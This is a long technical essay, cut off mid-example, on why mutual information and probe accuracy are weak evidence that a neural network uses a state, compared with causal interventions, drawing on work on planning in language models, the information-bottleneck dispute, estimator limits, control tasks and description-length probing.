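# Mutual information versus causal structure as evidence of mechanism in neural networks

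## Three claims about a network's inner workings, and the terms needed to judge them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies what those steps do, and much of its evidence is of two kinds. The first is how much information an internal state of the network shares with something else, such as the input or the text the network later generates. The standard measure of this is mutual information. The second is how the output changes when researchers alter the internal state, which tests the network's causal structure directly.

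The two kinds of evidence can conflict. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had language models finish rhyming couplets, and found that a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the end of the first line. But when they replaced that state with one from a line that called for a different rhyme, the largest models in two of their three families almost never switched to the new rhyme.

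The claim that a model "represents the rhyme at the line break" could mean any of three things, and the couplet experiment supports only the weakest for those two models.

A state *carries* a property if it is informative about that property, so that an observer who sees the state can guess the property better than one who does not. Failure to guess the property counts against the claim only if the attempt was thorough. The failure of one weak classifier is weak evidence, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns against concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent.

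A network *uses* a state for a property if its output depends on the state because of that property. Replacing the state with zeros may reduce the output to nonsense, but this shows only that the output depends on something in the state, which may not be the property. A better test replaces the state with one from an input that differs in the property. If the output doesn't change, that is evidence against use.

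A network *computes by* a stated algorithm if its internal steps match the steps of that algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition (addition as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2) in an unexpected way. It used a method based on the Fourier transform, which turns the numbers into waves and combines the waves, instead of the simple carries a person might use. Both methods give the same answers but have different intermediate quantities, so checking the answers cannot show which one the network uses. If changing one of a proposed algorithm's supposed intermediate quantities inside the network shifts the output in a way the algorithm does not predict, that is evidence against the proposal.

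In this field, a *mechanism* consists of the parts of a network, and the causal relations among them, that produce a behaviour. Claiming that something is part of a mechanism therefore implies at least that the network uses it to produce that behaviour.

A claim that a model plans is a claim of use with further conditions. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call an internal representation a plan only if it meets two conditions. It must cause the model to produce a particular word or concept later than the next word, and it must cause the model to write preceding text that suits that word or concept. Given their prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write *an* before it can write *accountant*, so a representation of *accountant* that causes both words meets both conditions. Given "The capital of Texas", a representation of *Austin*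 may well cause the later *Austin*, but it probably doesn't meet the second condition, because the model would have written *is* in between anyway.

Hanna and Ameisen also explain why predicting the future word is too weak a test of planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a classifier could probably predict many of its future outputs from its internal state, even though counting by twos takes no planning.

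Other definitions require more or less than this. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call planning successful only if the lead-up also makes the target word more likely. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires that suppressing the relevant component change the next word and at least one more word before the target. Ma and Rui test only whether replacing the state redirects the rhyme. A model could pass their test but write the same lead-up it would have written without a plan, which would fail Hanna and Ameisen's second condition.

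### What a transformer computes

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one of the two models unaffected by the replaced state, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Each token of the prompt enters the network as a vector, which each layer updates in turn. The vector at one layer and one token position is a *hidden state*. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and each of its hidden states is a list of 5,120 numbers.

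Every layer makes two additions to the hidden state. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified,

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) then transforms each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the existing state, so the state at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

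In models that generate text, attention covers only the current and earlier positions. The hidden state at the end of a couplet's first line therefore cannot depend on the second line. If that state contains information about the coming rhyme, the information comes from the first line or from what the network has computed from it.

At the last position, the top layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one. It can pick at random according to the probabilities or always take the most probable token, which researchers call greedy sampling.

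A forward pass, which is one run from the text to the probabilities, is a fixed function of its input. The same weights and prompt give the same hidden states and probabilities every time, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. Information theory requires random variables, but a hidden state has no uncertainty on a single prompt. The probabilities in a mutual information estimate therefore have to come from outside the forward pass, through the researcher's choice of prompts and any random token sampling. Ma and Rui trained their classifier on greedy completions, so all the variation in that part of their study came from the 1,200 couplets they started with.

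Mutual information thus depends on both the network and the set of prompts. If a researcher keeps only prompts on which the model ends the second line with an *-ight* word, the mutual information between any hidden state and the rhyme family is zero, even though the network's weights have not changed.

### Entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information

The entropy of a variable Z measures how uncertain its value is:

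H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The sum runs over the possible values z. With the logarithm to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. (Capital H stands for entropy, small h for a hidden state.)

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another:

I(h; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

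Here H(Z | h) is the average entropy that Z still has for an observer who knows h.

Take an invented network whose hidden state at the line break has only two possible values, A and B, and whose second line always ends in either an *-ight* word or an *-ear* word. Over some set of prompts, the four combinations occur with these probabilities:

| | Ends in *-ight* | Ends in *-ear* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
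| State A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| State B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Before seeing the state, an observer faces even odds on the rhyme, so H(Z) = 1 bit. If the state is A, the odds become 0.8 to 0.2, and the remaining entropy is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.722 bits.

State B gives the same figure with the rhymes swapped, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. Calculating it from the rhyme to the state also gives 0.278 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't show which variable influenced the other.

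Conditional mutual information is what remains between two variables for an observer who already knows a third:

I(h; Z | W) = H(Z | W) − H(Z | h, W)

Let W be the last word of the first line, either *fright* or *fear*, and suppose the state is A when W is *fright* and B when W is *fear*. An observer who knows W has 0.722 bits of uncertainty left about the rhyme. Also learning the state doesn't reduce that uncertainty, because W determines the state, so the conditional mutual information between the state and the rhyme given W is 0.

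Conditioning can also increase mutual information. For example, if Z records whether two fair coin flips match, either flip alone has zero mutual information with Z, but conditioning on the other flip raises this to one bit.

Hidden states are an extreme version of the *fright* and *fear* case. The full prompt and the weights together determine every hidden state computed from that prompt, so I(h; Z | prompt) is always 0, whether or not the network relies on the state.

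The last fact needed from information theory is the *data-processing inequality*: processing a variable cannot add information about its source. If C depends on A only through B, then

I(A; C) ≤ I(A; B)

The proof takes one line. The information that B and C jointly hold about A can be added up in either order:

I(A; B) + I(A; C | B) = I(A; C) + I(A; B | C)

The term I(A; C | B) is zero because C adds no information about A once B is known. The last term cannot be negative.

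In a transformer, the hidden states of one layer together determine all those of the next, so the total information they carry about the prompt can stay the same or fall with depth, but never rise. This limit does not apply to a single position, because attention can bring in information from other positions. The state at the line break, for example, may well carry more information about the preceding word at layer 30 than at layer 1. Later layers can also rearrange information so that a simple classifier can extract it more easily, an improvement that mutual information does not measure.

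### Observing a state and setting it

A *causal graph* is a diagram in which each point is a variable and each arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly affects. A *common cause* of two variables is a third variable from which arrows lead to both, either directly or through other variables. It can make the two vary together even if neither affects the other.

Researchers know every connection in a neural network, but they do not know in advance which ones matter for a given behaviour. In the invented network, the last word of the first line affects the state at the line break. It may also affect the rhyme by another route, because later positions can attend directly to the word. The word would then be a common cause of the state and the rhyme.

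An *intervention*, written do(h), sets an internal state h to a chosen value and runs the rest of the network from there. The state no longer depends on its usual causes, so the arrows into h are removed from the graph while the arrows out of it remain.

The probability p(y | h) is the frequency of output y among runs selected because the state h took a certain value. Those runs also differ from the rest in whatever else goes along with that value, including the last word. The probability p(y | do(h)) is the frequency of y when someone sets h to that value on every run, regardless of the prompt.

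Two versions of the invented network show how much these can differ. In the relay version, the rhyme depends on the last word only through the state at the line break. In the bypass version, later positions read the last word directly and nothing reads that state. Both versions produce exactly the table above, and in both the probability of *-ight* given state A is 0.8. If we set the state to A on all prompts, half of which end in *fright* and half in *fear*, the relay network ends 80% of its couplets in *-ight*, while the bypass network ends only 50% that way because its rhyme still follows the actual last word.

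*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If a hidden state predicts refusal, then refusal is decodable at that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the state and the refusal. If an intervention that sets the state changes how often the model refuses, then the state itself has an effect under the conditions tested. The paper does not call such a state *the* refusal mechanism, or assume that the effect will carry over to new kinds of jailbreak (prompts that trick a model into complying).

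### What a probe measures

The classifier in the couplet experiment is a *probe*, a separate model that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. Researchers run a trained network on a set of inputs, record the hidden states at some layer, and label each input with the property of interest. They then train the probe on the pairs of state and label, and test it. The original network does not change. Ma and Rui used linear probes, which compute one weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state for each possible answer and convert the sums into probabilities.

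A probe's loss puts a floor under the mutual information. The usual loss is cross-entropy: the average of −log₂ q(z | h), where q(z | h) is the probability the probe gave to the answer that turned out to be correct. It splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Z | h) + (average divergence of q from the true probabilities)

The divergence, named after Kullback and Leibler, is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Z | h). Subtract both from H(Z) and the bound follows:

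I(h; Z) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy

The bound applies to the expected loss on fresh data from the same set-up, and estimating that loss from a limited sample introduces further problems. Most software reports the loss in natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

In the invented network, a probe that assigns the likelier rhyme its true probability of 0.8 has a cross-entropy of 0.722 bits, and its lower bound on the mutual information reaches the full 0.278 bits. An underconfident probe that assigns 0.6 has a cross-entropy of 0.854 bits and a bound of only 0.146 bits. An overconfident probe that assigns 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 1.34 bits, which makes its bound negative and therefore useless. All three probes pick the right rhyme 80% of the time, so accuracy, which is often all that papers report, does not distinguish them.

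A better probe can only raise the lower bound towards the true value of I(h; Z). Belinkov describes the limitation of probing as a disconnect between the probe and the original network. Researchers train the two separately, and the probe's score does not depend on what the network does with the state afterwards. The best possible probe scores 0.278 bits in both the relay network and the bypass network.

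## Measuring the dependence between internal states

To measure the dependence between a hidden state and another variable, researchers have to choose both variables, the inputs, and a way to reduce thousands of dimensions to something they can count or predict. Each choice can change the result, sometimes by more than the effect under study.

### Variables and inputs

Mutual information is usually measured between a hidden state and a second variable, which may be a label such as the rhyme family, another hidden state, or the whole input. Using a label limits how much information there is to measure, because mutual information can't exceed the label's entropy. With 16 equally likely rhyme families, a state can carry at most 4 bits about the family. Two hidden states of 5,120 numbers each may share far more information, and much of it, such as the language of the prompt, may be irrelevant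 to the behaviour being studied.

The choice of inputs affects both the mutual information and what a high probe score means. Suppose *light* ends lines in both a probe's training set and its test set. The probe can memorise that states produced by *light* go with *-ight*, and it will score well without having found anything in the states that relates to rhyme in general. Memorising words doesn't help if no word ends a line in both sets.

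### Why the exact value is often infinite or trivial

Let x be a random number between 0 and 1, and let a hidden state be the single number h = 2x. Then h determines x exactly. Each binary digit of x is worth one bit and the digits never end, so the mutual information I(x; h) is infinite. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that the mutual information between input and hidden state is also infinite in whole networks with continuous inputs, no internal noise, and activation functions such as tanh that never give two inputs the same output. There are exceptions, such as a unit that always outputs zero and so carries no information about the input.

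Bins or noise make the figure finite, but the figure then depends on them. If we sort h into 2ᵏ equal bins, the bin number is worth exactly k bits, so 8 bins give 3 bits and 1,024 bins give 10. If instead x follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and h is x plus independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, then

I(x; h) = ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²)

This is 3.3 bits for σ = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for σ = 0.01.

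Text is discrete, so for language models the exact mutual information is finite, but it is often trivial. If every prompt in a set produces a different hidden state, which can happen even with random weights, the state identifies the prompt, and the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the prompts. For 1,200 equally likely couplets, the number Ma and Rui started with, that is log₂ 1,200, or 10.2 bits. The state also determines any label that the prompt determines, including the rhyme under greedy sampling.

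### The information-plane dispute

A dispute over how networks learn was largely about this problem. It began with the information bottleneck, the theory that a good internal representation keeps the input's information about the label and discards the rest. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tracked each layer's mutual information with the input and with the label during training. It plotted each layer as a point on the information plane, a graph with these two quantities as its axes.

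Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks whose layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each input consisted of 12 bits, giving 4,096 possible inputs, and had a yes-or-no label. The hidden units used tanh, whose output flattens out near −1 and 1. They divided each unit's output into 30 equal bins, used the binned values to estimate each layer's mutual information with the input and the label, and repeated this for 50 random starts. The layers gained information about the label in a short early phase of training, then lost information about the input over a much longer phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression largely explained why deep networks don't overfit.

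Saxe and colleagues challenged the result in 2018. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) recounts that they found no compression phase with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. They attributed the original pattern to the flat ends of the tanh function, and they built a linear network that generalised without compressing. According to *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022), Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied in the public reviews that Saxe and colleagues had estimated mutual information wrongly.

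Goldfeld and colleagues then showed that neither side had been measuring mutual information. For 4,096 equally likely inputs to a noiseless tanh network, the true mutual information is 12 bits for practically any weights, so it can't fall during training. When they recomputed the curves with narrower bins, the estimates converged on 12 bits. The estimates from coarser bins had reflected clustering, because training pushed the tanh units towards −1 or 1 and states from the same class landed in the same bins.

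To make mutual information depend on the weights, researchers added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, both during training and when the network was used. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) stresses that earlier experiments used bins or noise only for measurement. A digit classifier made about 50 validation errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05, but 2,200 when the standard deviation was 0.5.

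In the noisy tanh network, mutual information with the input rose and later fell (compression) as the states moved closer together. A penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal stopped most units from reaching the flat ends of tanh, and compression almost disappeared. Test accuracy was still 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that compression and generalisation may not be causally related, and a comparison of two networks can't support much more than that. A network with linear units also compressed, so the flat ends of tanh can't fully explain compression.

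Some later estimates showed compression again. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* used bins that adapt to the network's activity, and *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* used a variational method. But the mathematical part of the dispute is over. Schwartz-Ziv's later *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the exact mutual information is infinite or constant and that the binned estimate measures clustering. How clustering affects generalisation is an empirical question that the binned curves could not answer.

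This problem persists. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) sorts hidden states into learned codes to study planning. It warns that absolute values of mutual information can mislead, and compares only values from the same set-up. Yet an appendix takes a continuous X, lets Y equal X half the time and zero otherwise, and gives their mutual information as 1.66 bits. That would be right if X had ten equally likely non-zero values, but for a continuous X the mutual information is infinite.

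### Counting codes

Binning every unit separately becomes impractical as layers grow. With 30 bins per unit, a ten-unit layer has 30¹⁰ cells, about 590 trillion. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per unit on their digit classifier, and nearly every one of 10,000 images was still the only one in its cell.

A learned code compresses the whole state at once. An encoder network assigns each state to one of K codes, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the state from the code alone. Researchers then estimate mutual information by counting how often each pair of codes occurs together. By the data-processing inequality, the codes cannot share more information than the states do, and K codes can carry at most log₂ K bits, or 6 bits for 64 codes. Because the encoder keeps whatever helps to rebuild the state, the codes may lose the property of interest if it accounts for little of the state's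 variation. A low value is therefore poor evidence that the states are independent.

Counting also overstates the dependence between the codes. Even when two codes are independent, chance makes some pairs occur slightly more often than independence predicts and others slightly less, and the formula for mutual information treats all these deviations as dependence. For Kx and Ky codes and N independent samples, the average error is about

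+(Kx − 1)(Ky − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign, but the sign must be plus. An estimate computed from counts is never negative, so when the true value is zero, it can only be too high.

With 256 codes for one state and 64 for the other, the numerator is 255 × 63 = 16,065. The error is then 0.116 bits at 100,000 samples and 0.0116 bits at a million. Suppose the true mutual information is 0.05 bits at one token position and 0.01 bits at another:

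| | True value | Average estimate, N = 100,000 | Average estimate, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.05 | 0.166 | 0.062 |
| Position 2 | 0.01 | 0.126 | 0.022 |
| Ratio | 5 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

With 100,000 samples, a fivefold drop in mutual information from one position to the next can appear as estimates that differ only by a factor of 1.3, and a reader might conclude that the dependence persists. Normalising does not correct this, because it divides both estimates by the same maximum and leaves their ratio unchanged.

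Subtracting the error from the estimate helps, but the formula is a large-sample approximation that assumes every pair of codes can occur. Here there are 16,384 possible pairs and about six samples per pair at the smaller N. The formula also assumes independent samples, but a million tokens from a thousand texts are not all independent.

A researcher can check the estimate by pairing each state's code with the partner code from another randomly chosen prompt and computing it again. This shuffling removes the true dependence but keeps the frequency of every code. If the real pairs give 0.126 bits and the shuffled pairs average 0.116, subtracting the shuffled average leaves about 0.01 bits.

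### Trained lower bounds

Two hidden states may share hundreds of bits, far more than can be measured with a few hundred codes. Trained lower bounds on mutual information are computed from the states directly. In contrastive predictive coding, a network learns to pick a state's true partner out of a batch of candidates, and the better it does, the higher the bound. But with 512 candidates, the bound cannot exceed log₂ 512 = 9 bits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out this limit in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, and add that the variance of another estimator, NWJ, grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

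A better estimator would not solve the problem. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that turns N samples into a lower bound and is right at least 99% of the time whatever the distribution. They prove that for N of at least 50, with probability at least 0.96, the bound comes out no higher than

2 ln N + 5 nats

A nat is 1.44 bits, so the limit is about 40 bits for 100,000 samples and 47 bits for a million.

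For any distribution over a huge number of values, the proof constructs a second distribution over only a fixed multiple of N² values. The second distribution's rare values are spread so thinly that a sample of size N will almost never contain any of them twice, so its samples look just like samples from the original. A method that must be correct for both distributions can't give a value higher than the second one's entropy, which is at most the logarithm of its number of values, or roughly 2 ln N.

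The result contradicts a published guarantee for MINE, a popular neural estimator, and McAllester and Stratos traced the contradiction to an error in the guarantee's proof. They suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. Each estimate tends to be too high, so the difference can err in either direction, but the method outperformed the existing lower bounds in their synthetic experiments.

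This matters little for a label with 16 values, where the mutual information is at most 4 bits. But nobody can certify from a feasible sample that two states share hundreds of bits without making assumptions about the distribution.

### Usable information

For a small set of labels, a probe is the practical choice. Xu and colleagues offer a definition under which a limited probe gives more than a lower bound and measures something worth knowing in its own right. Fix a family V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes. Let H_V(Z | h) be the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of V can reach when it receives h, and H_V(Z) the lowest without h. The *usable information* is the difference:

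I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

The family V must include predictors that ignore h, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

In the earlier example of two coin flips, where Z records whether they match, a hidden state that holds both flips as separate numbers has 1 bit of mutual information with Z. A linear probe can't do better than even odds on the match, so the usable information for linear probes is 0. If the next layer computes the match and stores it as a separate number, the usable information rises to 1 bit and the mutual information stays at 1 bit. Processing can therefore create usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has full mutual information with its plain text but almost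 no usable information for a reader who can't break the code.

Restricting the family V also makes estimation feasible. For suitably limited families, the error from N samples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, even in high dimensions. However, every value depends on the family chosen, so "the state has 0.3 bits about the rhyme" means little unless the reader knows which family was used.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also object that usable information can depend on the scale of a continuous target. If V contains linear predictors that assume a fixed amount of noise, multiplying the target by 10 multiplies the usable information by 100, although the target's content is unchanged. Categorical labels such as rhyme families have no scale, so they avoid this problem.

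*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also uses a single-prompt version of the measure, which compares the log-probability of the correct label with and without the input. The difference is negative when the predictor would have done better to ignore the input, so it can reveal prompts where the predictor fails despite a good average.

### Control tasks and description length

If a state preserves its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn almost any labelling from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to see how much of a probe's score comes from this flexibility. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and probes that give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so *cat* might count as a verb in every sentence.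 A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word. The probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task is its *selectivity*.

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Their accuracy on the real tags is nearly equal, but the linear probe's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 26.0 points against 4.5. When Hewitt and Liang cut the larger probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on the random tags fell to 80.6% and its accuracy on the real tags barely changed. The choice of measure also changed which layer looked better. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4).

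High selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation encodes a property than Barez and colleagues take it to be. The random tag is a fixed function of the word, so any state that identifies the word also carries the full random tag. Selectivity compares how easily a probe can extract the property and the random tag, and the state may carry both. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives an example with a probe that uses a prompted language model. The probe learned the random tags with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real property. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

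Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction directly. Imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In their *online code*, she sends a small first block without any model. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, and so on. The codelength is

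L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block | their states)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and each p comes from a probe trained on all the earlier blocks. A probe that needs many examples pays for its early mistakes. Their alternative, the *variational code*, instead charges for a description of the probe's weights along with the remaining errors. On average neither code can save more than I(h; Z) bits per label relative to coding the labels by their frequencies alone.

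Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, with a probe that has two hidden layers. The codelengths below come from the variational code:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Codelength in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 |

At layer 1, accuracy on the real tags and the random tags differs by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. That is roughly 0.5 bits per word for the random tags and 0.09 for the real ones, averaged over about 950,000 training words. At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the random tags never had the shorter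 codelength.

The online code gave similar results (96 and 515 kilobits at layer 1), which is reassuring because the two codes measure effort in different ways. Codelength still depends on the probe's form and how it trains, and a short code does not show whether the network uses the property.

### Untrained networks and restricted shuffles

An untrained network shows how much a probe can extract without any learning in the layers under study. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. In this experiment, which used a different dataset, part-of-speech probes reached 91.3% accuracy on the embeddings alone, 95.7% on the first random layer and 97.8% on the first trained layer. Most of the gain over the embeddings therefore came from mixing in the surrounding words, which random weights can also do. The variational codelengths,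 in the same order, were 483, 273 and 209 kilobits.

Controls with shuffled labels catch different errors, and their results depend on what the shuffle preserves. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes after exchanging labels between sequences, but moved each sequence's labels as a block, so position stayed informative. On a bracket-matching task, the control probes scored about 24%, which is what position alone allows, and the real probes scored 100%. This kind of control can expose leaks between training and test data, but it does not test memorisation, because nothing a probe memorises about one sequence helps it with another.

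Position was a more serious confound in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). Its probes predicted from a hidden state whether copying that state into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often for states early in the chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC (the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure) than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so their predictions did not depend on position alone.

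Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, shows how an apparent finding can disappear under a placebo control. He took snapshots of small networks during training and tried to match snapshots from different runs that would respond alike to a temporary change in the training settings. Adding fifteen internal measurements to weight norm and loss improved the matching by 16.1%. He then swapped the measurements between runs while preserving the part of each that weight norm and loss could predict. Thirty per cent of these placebo versions did at least as well as the real measurements. A full shuffle would also have removed the link to weight norm and loss, so it could not have tested whether the measurements added anything to them.

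## Reading the result: what a dependence shows and what it leaves open

Suppose a researcher knows the exact mutual information between a hidden state and a property, with no error from bins, codes or small samples. For a whole hidden state, the researcher could usually have worked out this value without examining the network. Even where the value is informative, it doesn't establish whether the network uses the state.

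### Information that is present by construction

A state that is different for every prompt reveals whatever the prompt reveals. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this into a theorem about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Let S be a sentence, T a property such as the part of speech of one of its words, and R the hidden states that BERT computes from S. Because R is a function of S, the data-processing inequality gives I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If the function is one-to-one, S is also a function of R, and the inequality holds in the other direction. Therefore

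I(T; R) = I(T; S)

The proof does not depend on training or depth. As long as the states stay distinct, a network with random weights has exactly as much information about syntax as a trained one, and the first layer of either network has as much as the last.

Comparing a state with a simpler baseline doesn't help. Suppose perfect probes measure how much more BERT's states reveal about a word's part of speech than the word alone does. The difference is I(T; S | W), where T is the part of speech, S is the sentence and W is the word. This is how much the rest of the sentence adds once the word is known, which is a property of the language and not of BERT.

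Real probes are imperfect. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, on part-of-speech tags in eleven languages. BERT's estimated advantage was positive in only five languages and never exceeded 0.27 bits. In Turkish it was −0.13 bits, although the true value cannot be negative. The estimates depended partly on how hard each probe was to train.

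Pimentel and colleagues assumed that the states were distinct. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for transformers that generate text. Under their conditions, these models are injective with probability one, meaning that different prompts give different final-layer states at the last token. The proof requires a finite vocabulary and prompt length, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training by finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. The network's components must also be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the common activation function GELU has but ReLU does not.

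For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final states is then a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the prompts, using an attention head that copies the first token at which they differ. The probability that random initial weights give both prompts the same final state, called a collision, is therefore zero. Training does not create collisions either, because a step of gradient descent can't map a region of weights that has volume onto a set that has none.

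Collisions are possible outside these conditions. For example, two tokens with identical embeddings are interchangeable, and rounding the weights to a few values could in principle merge states. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared about 343 billion pairs, again finding no collisions. They also found none in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits.

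The theorem treats states as exact real numbers, but a state made of 5,120 16-bit numbers can take at most 2⁸¹⁹²⁰ values. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, there are more possible prompts than states once prompts reach about 4,760 tokens, so some long prompts must share a state. A sample is still very unlikely to contain two that share a state.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity gives probing a sound foundation, because a failed probe can't mean that the information is missing. But injectivity also makes a successful probe less informative. If the whole state is certain to carry every property of the prompt, we already know that it carries the one the probe finds.

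### Information for a limited reader

The usual reply is that the relevant information is what a limited reader can extract. Later layers perform a fixed number of simple operations, so they can't run an arbitrary procedure to recover the prompt. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommend that the field study how easily information can be extracted instead of how much there is. One measure of extractable information, usable information, fixes the family of permitted probes. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines another, in which the reader has prior beliefs and limited data. Such a reader can overfit and predict worse after seeing the state than before. Like usable information, this measure can rise from one layer to the next.

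How much can be recovered from a network's states depends heavily on the reader, meaning the procedure that decodes them. Nikolaou and colleagues gave their reader the weights of GPT-2 Small and the states at every position of one layer. Starting at the first position, it tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state, then does the same for each later position. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

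*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) sets a harder task, which is to reconstruct 512 tokens of text from a small transformer's final state at the last position alone. Badger froze the transformer and trained a second network to do the reconstruction. It identified 5.01% of the tokens when the transformer had been trained to predict text and 4.67% when it was untrained. The same method recovered 33.5% from a transformer trained to make its input recoverable, so it can extract more when more is accessible. A state may therefore identify its prompt in principle even though a network trained with ample resources can recover almost none of the prompt from it.

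This reply makes probing informative again, but it accepts that the presence of information alone isn't evidence of mechanism. The result now describes both the state and the probe the researcher chose to read it. A linear probe's success is relevant to the claim that the network uses the information only if later layers read the state in a similar way, which the probe doesn't test.

### Dependence without effect

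*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network small enough to work out by hand. It takes three digits i, j and k and outputs their sum. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the output.

Let the digits be independent and uniform on 0 to 9. The first unit has full information about i + j, so the figure is the entropy of i + j. Of the 100 pairs of digits, one gives a sum of 0, two give 1, and so on up to ten that give 9 and back down to one that gives 18. The entropy is 4.03 bits. The sum of all three digits has an entropy of 4.35 bits. For an observer who knows i + j, only k remains uncertain, which is worth log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so the first unit has 4.35 − 3.32 = 1.03 bits about the output. The other figures follow in the same way:

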